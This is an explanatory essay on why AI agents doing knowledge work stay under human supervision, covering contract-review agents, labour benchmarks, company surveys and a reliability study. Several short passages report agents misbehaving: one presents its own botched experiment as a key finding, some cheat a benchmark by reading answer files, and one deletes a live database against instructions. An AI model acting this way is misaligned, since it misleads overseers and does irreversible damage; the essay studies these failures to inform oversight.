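# Trust, Checking and Supervision as Limits on AI Agents in Knowledge Work

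## What supervised AI agents are and what it means to trust one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files, code or email. Companies use agents for knowledge work, which is paid work that produces information, analysis, text, code, design or decisions. Agents can now complete many tasks that analysts, lawyers and programmers do, yet most organisations still have a person approve or check the result. Supervision here means any arrangement in which a person approves, watches, checks or can undo what an agent does. It persists partly because of how agents behave and partly because of how supervision itself works. Checking takes time, reviewers see only some of the work, and somebody has to answer for the outcome.

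There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and lists common features instead: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* because they had to decide which products to catalogue. They required that a system work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, this meant at least three tool calls (requests from the model to other software, for instance to open a file or send a message) without human help, and permission to write to a computer as well as read from it.

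### One job, from goal to effect

Suppose a company lawyer pastes a clause from a supplier's contract into a chatbot and asks whether it is normal. She reads the answer and decides what to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends its chat product for this kind of work, which fits inside a single conversation. A wrong answer does no damage until the lawyer acts on it. Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm through what people do with the output, from agents, which can cause harm directly.

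Now suppose she gives an agent the supplier's whole contract file, which holds a main agreement, an order form with the price, and a link to a separate annex on data protection. The agent's goal is to review the file, flag unusual terms and write a memo on whether the company can sign. We can follow this work closely in *Vendor Agreement Review*, Anthropic's instructions for an agent that does this job.

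The agent first loads the department's playbook, which records the terms the company normally insists on, the fallbacks it has accepted, what it never accepts and who approves exceptions. "Unusual" therefore means a departure from this company's habits, whatever the rest of the market does. The agent's plan is then to read the contract once, quickly, to establish the parties, the price and how long the contract lasts, and to look for the one term that the team treats as a deal-breaker. After that, it compares the contract with the playbook clause by clause, notes any missing standard provisions and works out whose approval the deal needs.

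Most of those steps involve tool calls. The agent opens the files, fetches the annex from the web, searches the company's contract store for earlier deals with the same supplier, and looks up a statute in a research database. Anthropic's *Claude for the Legal Industry* (2026) lists connections to contract repositories, Word, Outlook and the signature service Docusign, so such an agent can work across many systems. Its output is the memo, which quotes each clause that departs from the playbook beside the company's position, with a rating of the legal risk and replacement wording ready to paste.

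So far nothing has left the department. But the agent may also be able to send the supplier its redlines (proposed edits marked in the text), which the supplier will treat as the company's negotiating position, or to send the contract for signature, which will bind the company once signed. Anthropic's instructions forbid the agent to send anything for signature without an explicit instruction. If the user is not a lawyer, the agent must also ask whether an attorney has reviewed the matter, and wait for a yes, before sending redlines.

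The lawyer has delegated discretion along with action, as Passi and Singh describe it in *The Oversight Fallacy*. In their account, a language model interprets the goal and makes the plan, a layer of software carries the plan out, and either can fail. If the order form is missing from a file, for example, an agent might fill in a plausible price. Because the price determines who must approve the contract, the agent would also be deciding, without anyone noticing, whether the general counsel sees the deal. The instructions forbid this and require the agent to ask. They also forbid it to assume that an annex it has not read does not exist. A lawyer working with a chatbot makes such small choices herself, but an agent's choices go unnoticed unless someone has anticipated them.

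### Freedom as a separate setting

An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that it does not simply rise with ability. Developers can have a very able contract agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow task. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from action-space, which is what an agent's tools and permissions let it do. An agent with read-only access to the contract store cannot alter anything, however freely it plans. If it also has Outlook and Docusign, it can commit the company to a payment by following the same plan.

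I would not separate autonomy from ability too sharply, and Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy. Their proposed test for autonomy measures the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate, and a weak agent will need more. Still, the distinction makes it possible to ask how far an agent's abilities exceed the freedom its users give it, which researchers have tried to measure.

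### Forms of supervision

Feng and colleagues rank autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Other scales use conflicting terms. In one by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI. In practice, a legal department needs to know what the lawyer has to do and how late she can still stop a mistake.

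She puts in the most effort when she does the review herself with the agent's help. She reads the contract, decides what to look at next, and asks the agent to summarize the annex or suggest a clause. A bad suggestion enters the work only if she adopts it.

She can instead let the agent do the review but approve each step herself. The agent proposes to open a file, apply a playbook position or draft an edit, then waits for her approval. She can stop an error before the step takes effect and before later steps build on it. Approving every step means frequent interruptions, so products limit them. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them or run commands. IMDA recommends reserving approvals for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as sending messages or making payments, and unusual behaviour. Under that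 rule, the contract agent would read files without asking but would need approval before writing to the supplier.

With approval of the finished output, the agent completes the memo alone and the lawyer reviews it before anyone uses it. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore staff, for example, treat AI-drafted sections of internal reports as first drafts and check their accuracy and completeness before approving them. The reviewer can still stop an error before it has any effect outside the department, but correcting it may require redoing much of the work. If the agent mistook the company for the seller on the first page, it compared every later clause with the wrong half of the playbook. This arrangement protects the company only if the agent had no power to act before the review, because rejecting a memo does not undo an email the agent has already sent.

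With watching and interrupting, the agent keeps working unless the lawyer, who follows its work on screen, pauses or redirects it. She may catch the mix-up of buyer and seller within a minute, far earlier than she would in the finished memo. She may also miss it, and then nothing stops the agent. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Staufer and colleagues describe some business platforms that have no such button for a single agent, so the user can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Watching ranks low in effort because it requires few decisions, though an hour of close watching may tire a lawyer more than reading a memo would.

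Auditing a sample afterwards takes the least effort. For example, the agent handles every small contract, and once a month a lawyer rereads ten of them. By then the company has signed the contracts, so the audit can't prevent any errors in them. The legal department may still be able to renegotiate or terminate a faulty contract, and it can correct the playbook before the agent repeats the mistake in the next fifty.

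Departments can mix these. Anthropic's *Legal*, an add-on for in-house lawyers, sorts incoming confidentiality agreements into those fit for standard approval, those that counsel should look at and those that need a full review. People can also set limits before the agent starts, such as folders it cannot open or a ceiling on tool calls. Passi and Singh call this work steering. It prevents some errors, but only those that somebody foresaw.

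### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The form a department picks depends on how far it trusts the agent, and in ordinary speech "trust" covers several things. In the strict sense, trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on the agent. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the agent's work. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) traces this distinction to Lee and See, who wrote about people and automation. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and concerns whether people are justified in relying on it.

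*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in relation to a particular commitment. A system is trustworthy with respect to a commitment if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if she believes it is capable and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. So the contract agent might deserve trust for extracting renewal dates but not for judging whether an indemnity is tolerable. Under the paper's test, trust is warranted if it would change when someone changed the system's ability to keep the commitment. If the agent started missing every third problem clause, a lawyer who had been comparing its memos with the contracts would soon trust it less. A lawyer who trusted it because the memos were well laid out would trust it as much as before, which means her trust was unwarranted even when the agent was performing well.

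Reliance can differ from both. A lawyer with forty contracts due on Friday may sign off on memos from an agent she distrusts. Her colleague may think highly of the agent and still reread a large contract, because he has the time and knows the subject better. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* against inferring reliance from measures of trust. A company can learn little about whether its staff read the contracts by surveying them on whether they trust their agents.

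Too much trust and too little both cost money. If the lawyer trusts the agent too much, she accepts a memo that missed an automatic renewal, and the company pays for another year of software it meant to drop. If she trusts it too little, she rereads all eighty pages and the agent saves her no time, or she dismisses a correct warning about unlimited liability. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. The same person can do both at different times. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people accept more wrong advice when their trust is high after the previous task, and ignore more right advice when it is low.

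The ideal between the two is appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis describe as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system does not rely on it appropriately, however good her results. This seems to me too strict for a business. A lawyer has to spend time checking to tell the good flags from the bad ones, and on a small contract an occasional miss may cost less than that time. Supervision takes staff time, but it lets an organisation rely on an agent it does not fully trust.

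### What the need for supervision depends on

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. If the contract agent once found a sentence on page 61 that lifts the cap on the supplier's liability claims, it has the capability. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs. A reliable agent would find that sentence again tomorrow, find it in a poor scan of the same file, and signal doubt when it was likely to miss it. Researchers have formal metrics for reliability that are separate from the average success rate. The lawyer needs to know both, because she can't tell from a 90% success rate which memos missed such a sentence.

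Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work is right, and it can vary within one memo. If the agent quotes clause 8.2 and calls it a departure from the playbook, the lawyer can check by reading that clause in the contract. But if the agent reports that the file contains no other unusual terms, she has to read the whole file to confirm it, which is the work she wanted to avoid by using the agent.

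Transparency helps with some of this. It is how far a reviewer can see what the agent did, on what evidence and why. Anthropic's instructions require a source tag on every legal citation in the memo. Citations the model recalled from its training carry a warning to verify them, and those from a legal research service carry the service's name. The lawyer then knows which to check first, though any of them could still be wrong.

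Accountability means that an identifiable party has to explain an outcome, bear sanctions for it and make good the harm, none of which an agent can do. The memo names the person who must approve the contract, and Anthropic states that licensed attorneys should review everything its legal add-on produces. If the company signs and the sentence on page 61 later makes it liable without limit, the company will pay, and the general counsel will have to explain the outcome to the board and may lose her job.

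## How far agents' abilities exceed the freedom they are given

Nobody has measured the gap between ability and freedom directly. Some researchers give agents whole jobs and count how many they finish to a professional standard. Others ask companies what their agents may do without approval. Many of the test jobs involve design, video or architecture, while the questions to companies are mostly about software, so subtracting one percentage from the other would mean little. The test results still limit how large the gap can be, because a company that checks all the work of an agent that fails half its jobs is not holding back much ability.

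### Whole jobs from the freelance market

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, from product designs and floor plans to data analysis and games. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) built it mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project contains the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring altered to hold a stone of a different shape. Another involves turning a recorded voiceover for a tree-care company into an animated advertisement of about a minute. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

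The agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver the finished work. Human graders compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy its checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Graders therefore make one overall judgement and give written reasons. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which graders judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

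At the launch in October 2025, graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because almost every deliverable failed. Two graders who each accepted one deliverable in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time. The same agreement rate would be much stronger evidence now that agents pass more often.

The best agent at the launch had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had reached 8.3% and 15.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

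A better setup probably accounts for some of the rise up to July. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, gave the newer models a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent, which improved results by criticising each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. A company can buy much the same setup, so the July figures are a fair guide to what it could get, but they don't separate the models' own progress from the effect of the setup.

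Some of the failures would be easy to miss. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to catch this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader for this work and tuned it on earlier models until its overall pass rate matched that of the human graders. The automated grader then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human graders found. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but a client who relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

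A manager also cannot tell from the length of a job whether an agent will be able to do it. In programming tests, agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but on the index, their success rate was no lower for jobs that had taken the professional longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

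### Work from one employer's own staff

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own employees' work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks.

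Epoch had run a similar test in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models, the strongest of which were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment planning. Each model received roughly the context a new hire would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

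Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch graded agents' work with rubrics listing the criteria it would use to evaluate an employee. The two highest-scoring agents met 65% of these criteria on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

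These two measures can be far apart. If a task had ten criteria and an agent had a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it would still miss at least one criterion in about 40% of attempts. Real errors cluster, and some criteria matter more than others, so these figures are not estimates for Epoch's tasks. But an agent's rubric score can improve a great deal before anyone can stop checking its work.

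Agents did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's charts as examples but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

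Hong and colleagues removed basic chart drawing from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work, a small example of an employer giving an agent more freedom soon after it became good enough. Removing tasks that agents have mastered also means that Epoch's test will tend to understate what agents can do.

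### Why the results differ

Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 41.3% of the index's projects in the same month that it failed to meet Epoch's standard. The tasks and the standards must differ, because bad luck is an unlikely explanation. An agent with a 41.3% chance of passing each task would fail 11 in a row only about once in 350 tries.

Each index project includes the brief and files supplied by the freelancer who did the original work, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that nothing essential was missing. They excluded projects that required dealing with other people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded back-end programming (the parts of software that users don't see) because graders could not easily judge it on the index's web platform. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic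 value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such well-defined tasks would not mean that agents could automate a whole profession. An Epoch employee, by contrast, has to find the relevant context, work out which parts matter, and often decide what would count as a useful result.

The two standards also suit different buyers. A freelancer's client may accept a floor plan that is as good as the one he originally bought. A research institute publishes its employees' work under its own name, and one misread experiment can spoil an otherwise sound report. Epoch's test resembles a job more closely, but it covers 11 tasks at one small organisation whose staff set the standard, while the index covers 23 categories of work. I would trust the index more on how fast agents are improving, and Epoch's test more on whether an employer could let one work unsupervised.

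Epoch AI has reservations about the *Remote Labor Index*, which its catalogue of benchmarks labels "Not enough info". Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the index's 240 projects private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the test.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, used Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that it comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer but still falls well short in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. If he is right, they are also harder to write rules for. A legal department would find it harder to tell its staff how to check for poor judgement than to tell them to check every citation.

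### What organisations allow

In 2026 surveys, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let AI agents change production systems, the live software that customers and staff use, with automated tests as the only check. Among respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents, the share who already allowed some such changes, or were working to allow them within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, also reports that the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

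The 56% combines two groups of companies. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were still building towards it. If companies in the second group dropped their plans, the combined figure could fall sharply without any agent losing a permission it had. The figure also counts each company once, so a company that lets one agent correct typing errors on its website counts as much as one that lets dozens of agents release software.

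The fall may not be real. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies that deploy agents. Even a random sample of 118 would give the 56% a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. July's respondents were a separate group, and fewer of them had the final say over buying AI, 44% compared with 53% in August. Plumb notes that the fall also appears among respondents with the final say, from 88% to 61%, so the change in seniority does not explain it.

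Other differences between the two groups of companies might explain the change from July to August. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, which suggests the surveys reached different kinds of company. The August figures give a rough picture of what these companies allowed agents to do, but the trend from July deserves little weight.

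Of August's respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% said that within the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This doesn't show how often agents fail, since a company with hundreds of successful releases and one failure counts among the 61%. But it is a reason for caution, because many of these companies had seen that passing the tests didn't guarantee an agent would work after release.

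*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and studied 20 cases through interviews. It found that 68% of agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These findings describe working systems, so they are better evidence of how much autonomy agents are given than an executive's plans for next year. They still depend on what practitioners chose to report, and they date from 2025, before the models that raised the index from 2.5% to 41.3%.

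According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The figure comes from a single company with expert staff and early access to its own models. The person may have corrected a mistake or simply explained what to build, so the 88% is not an error rate. The other 12% may also have been reviewed before going live.

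Together, these sources suggest that companies commonly let agents do much of the work but far less commonly let them put it into effect alone. None of the sources shows that the supervision was unnecessary.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Use can lag behind ability for several reasons. Anthropic compared what people ask Claude to do with Eloundou and colleagues' earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could in theory speed up. Of the tasks it observed, 97% fell into categories rated as feasible. But some feasible tasks, such as authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies, did not appear at all. Anthropic suggests that the reasons may include limits of the models, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human verification. Such reasons fall under four broad explanations, which lead to different predictions.

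Supervision may be warranted because agents make enough serious mistakes to justify it. If so, companies should grant freedom task by task, starting where mistakes are rare or do little harm, and extend it soon after agents improve. Epoch did this with its basic charts, and the companies in VentureBeat's survey that allow unreviewed changes confine them to low-risk cases. Users share the worry, and named unreliability more often than any other concern in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people. Their concern doesn't prove that the caution is justified, but Epoch's test and the index both found plenty of work that a careful employer would have sent back.

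The effort of checking could also limit how much freedom agents get, even when they are usually right, since a lawyer who has to reread the whole file to confirm a memo may not bother with the agent. If so, we would expect companies to give agents the most freedom where a quick test reveals mistakes, even if the work is hard. A better model would change little unless its work also became easier to check. The fake bathroom picture fits this explanation, since the error was obvious in the 3D file but invisible in the picture. The automated grader's poor performance fits too, because people still had to do the laborious part.

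Slow organisational change would hold back even a perfect agent. Companies have approval rules, job descriptions and contracts that assume a person does the work, and regulated companies have to wait for the law to change. If this explains the gap, young companies should give the same agent more freedom on the same task, because they have fewer procedures to rewrite. Freedom should also grow over time even if models stop improving. VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56% would count against this explanation if it were real. DeepMind's figure is harder to reconcile with it, because people there still take part in most code changes even though few companies have had more reason or opportunity to reorganise around AI.

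If poor data and integration are the problem, agents fail at companies because they can't reach the right files or systems, or because nobody has written down what they need to know. Agents should then do well on self-contained projects and worse inside real organisations, which is roughly the difference between the index and Epoch's test. The same model should also improve when a company gives it better access to tools and records. But Epoch had given its agents accounts and the context a new hire would get, and missing files don't explain why GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery. Better access would probably help many agents without removing the need to check their judgement.

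The explanations can all be true at once, in different proportions for different work. Their predictions differ most clearly when a better model arrives and nothing else changes. If agents' mistakes justify the caution, companies should soon relax supervision on the tasks where the new model makes fewer mistakes. If the main obstacle is the work of checking, old procedures or missing data, most permissions should stay as they were. Testing this would require following the same companies through a model release and recording which permissions they changed for each task.

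## Whether an agent gives the same result twice and knows when it will fail

A company can use an agent's average success rate to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but not where to look for them. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore require different amounts of checking. If an agent always fails on the same recognisable tasks, people can do those tasks themselves and let it do the rest unsupervised, but if it might fail on any task on any day, someone has to check everything.

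In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure this difference and several related ones. They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

### Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time

Suppose a legal department tests two agents by having each review the same five contracts five times. Agent A gets three of the contracts right every time and the other two wrong every time. Agent B gets each contract right three times out of five. Both are right in 15 of 25 reviews, or 60%.

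Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents by their outcome consistency. For each task, p is the share of runs that succeeded:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A's consistency is 1 because on each contract it either always succeeds or always fails. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every contract, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

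Now suppose the department runs both agents five more times on each contract, with the same chances of success and each run independent of the others. Agent A succeeds at least once on 60% of the contracts and succeeds all five times on the same 60%. Agent B succeeds at least once on about 99% of the contracts (1 − 0.4⁵), but succeeds all five times on only about 8% (0.6⁵).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
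|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Chance of five successes in five runs | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The 0.99 is useful only to someone who can easily recognise a correct result. A programmer with a good automatic test could run Agent B until the test passed, and would succeed far more often than with Agent A. The legal department has no such test for a memo. Whichever contract Agent B reviews, there is a 40% chance that the memo is wrong, so a lawyer has to check every one. Even on a simple yes-or-no question, taking the majority answer of five runs would raise Agent B's success rate only from 60% to 68%.

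Agent A needs less supervision. If both of its failures involve contracts under foreign law, the lawyer can send such contracts to a colleague and stop routinely checking the others, provided she can recognise a problem contract before the agent starts. If the two failures have nothing visible in common, she knows not to give Agent A those two files again but has learned little about which other files it will get wrong.

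An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for consistency, so a high score doesn't prove quality. Consistency also limits what the lawyer can learn by running an agent twice and comparing the answers. In 48% of such pairs, one of Agent B's runs succeeds and the other fails, and the disagreement may alert her. When Agent A makes a mistake, it repeats it, so the second memo appears to confirm the first.

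### Robustness, predictability and safety

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is how well an agent keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, depends on how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

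The researchers used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps to reach a short factual answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

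Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's "temperature" to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. To test robustness, they reworded the instructions, made tool calls fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and field names. Each robustness score is an agent's success rate under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1.

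After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the actual success rate. The researchers group tasks with similar ratings, find the gap between confidence and success in each group, and give larger groups more weight:

calibration = 1 − weighted average of |success rate − average confidence|

If an agent claims 90% confidence in every memo and 55% of the memos are right, its calibration is 0.65.

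Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The researchers pair each success with each failure and count:

discrimination = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

Random ratings would score about 0.5. An agent that always reports 60% confidence and succeeds 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a lawyer decide which memos to read. Ratings that are all far too low could help her a lot if the bad memos got the lowest ones. Good discrimination would even solve much of the problem with Agent B, because she could focus on the runs where it reported low confidence.

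For safety, the model GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations that do occur, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score combines them:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

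Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score as the mean of its consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score has the same weakness on its own. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of its tasks gets a safety score of 0.975, while one that commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks gets 0.99. A company might well prefer the agent with the minor violations. Replit's coding agent committed a severe violation in 2025, when it deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

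### Uneven progress over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy (the average success rate) rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

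Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The narrower range understates the progress because robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room to improve. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84.

Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, but these scores are easy to misread. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, largely because it fails so regularly. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, partly because they are accurate. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task scores about 0.81 even if its failures are random, so the measure depends more on accuracy than the researchers intended. Testing each task only five times also raises the scores of erratic agents. An agent that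 succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would have mostly successes or mostly failures by chance.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely on GAIA, which makes them hard to budget for.

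Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Older models often gave incorrect work a high confidence rating, while newer models' ratings are closer to their true success rate. But nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident on the customer service tasks.

Discrimination improved less evenly. It generally rose on the customer service tasks, but most models' confidence ratings were still no better than chance at picking out the correct results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. On GAIA, most models could tell their successes from their failures to some extent, but recent models were no better at it than older ones, and a few were worse.

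The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, the same as an agent that is 27.9% accurate. A lawyer who read only the memos with the lowest confidence scores would find few more errors than if she picked memos at random. Princeton also scores each agent by the squared gap between its confidence and the result, which rewards both calibration and discrimination. The most accurate agent gets 0.81, and would have got 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence every time. The agent with the highest overall reliability is slightly less accurate, at 74.6%, but its discrimination score is 0.75. It may be the better choice for a department that can't read everything.

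Most agents coped well with failing tools and renamed fields. They had more trouble when instructions kept their meaning but were reworded to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On the tracker, agents kept 76% to 96% of their usual accuracy on reworded instructions. Several models got markedly worse on GAIA, while most of the recent ones lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request in τ-bench leaves few valid sequences of actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question in GAIA can lead to an entirely different web search. If they are right, two colleagues who phrase the same research request differently may get work of different quality from the same agent.

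Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation. The drop is encouraging for companies that let agents act, but the finding depends on GPT-4o's ability to recognise violations, and Rabanser and colleagues list automated judging as a limitation.

Flaws in a test can also look like flaws in an agent. Once the researchers dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent, because the old answer key had marked some confident, correct work as wrong. On GAIA, Princeton found that agents could cheat by opening a file containing the answers, and that many went straight to copies of the test online. The published version of the study closes these loopholes.

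### What the study leaves untested

In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, none using a model released after May. Princeton had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 or any of the models that followed it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the top three models on Epoch AI's combined index were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead. The tracker includes none of these five models, nor Google's Gemini 4.

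These omissions matter because the newer models are much more capable, as their *Remote Labor Index* results show. Reliability may have lagged behind capability again, as it did in earlier generations, but the Princeton results can't show whether it did.

The study is also narrow. Neither benchmark includes tasks like writing a contract memo or a research report. With only 26 airline tasks, an agent's success rate could easily be off by eight percentage points because of which tasks were included. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions) per benchmark. They have not yet tested the widely used coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which might have quite different reliability profiles. They also set the temperature to zero, so agents run with more randomness may be less consistent than the scores suggest.

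### Whether better agents will make reliability redundant

An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence, so making agents more capable would be enough if they reached 100% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but point out that agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks and that developers keep moving on to harder ones. Below 100%, two equally accurate agents can still differ as much as Agents A and B.

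In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent doing unsupervised, high-stakes work must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stops mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this accuracy. They also don't expect reliability itself to keep rising at a steady pace, because they think raising it from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%.

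That threshold seems too high for much ordinary knowledge work. A department that handles 1,000 small contracts a year would get ten faulty reviews at 99% accuracy and one at 99.9%. If a typical fault costs a few hundred dollars, ten unpredictable faults may well cost less than paying lawyers to read 1,000 memos. But even one fault a year may be too many if it could expose the company to unlimited liability.

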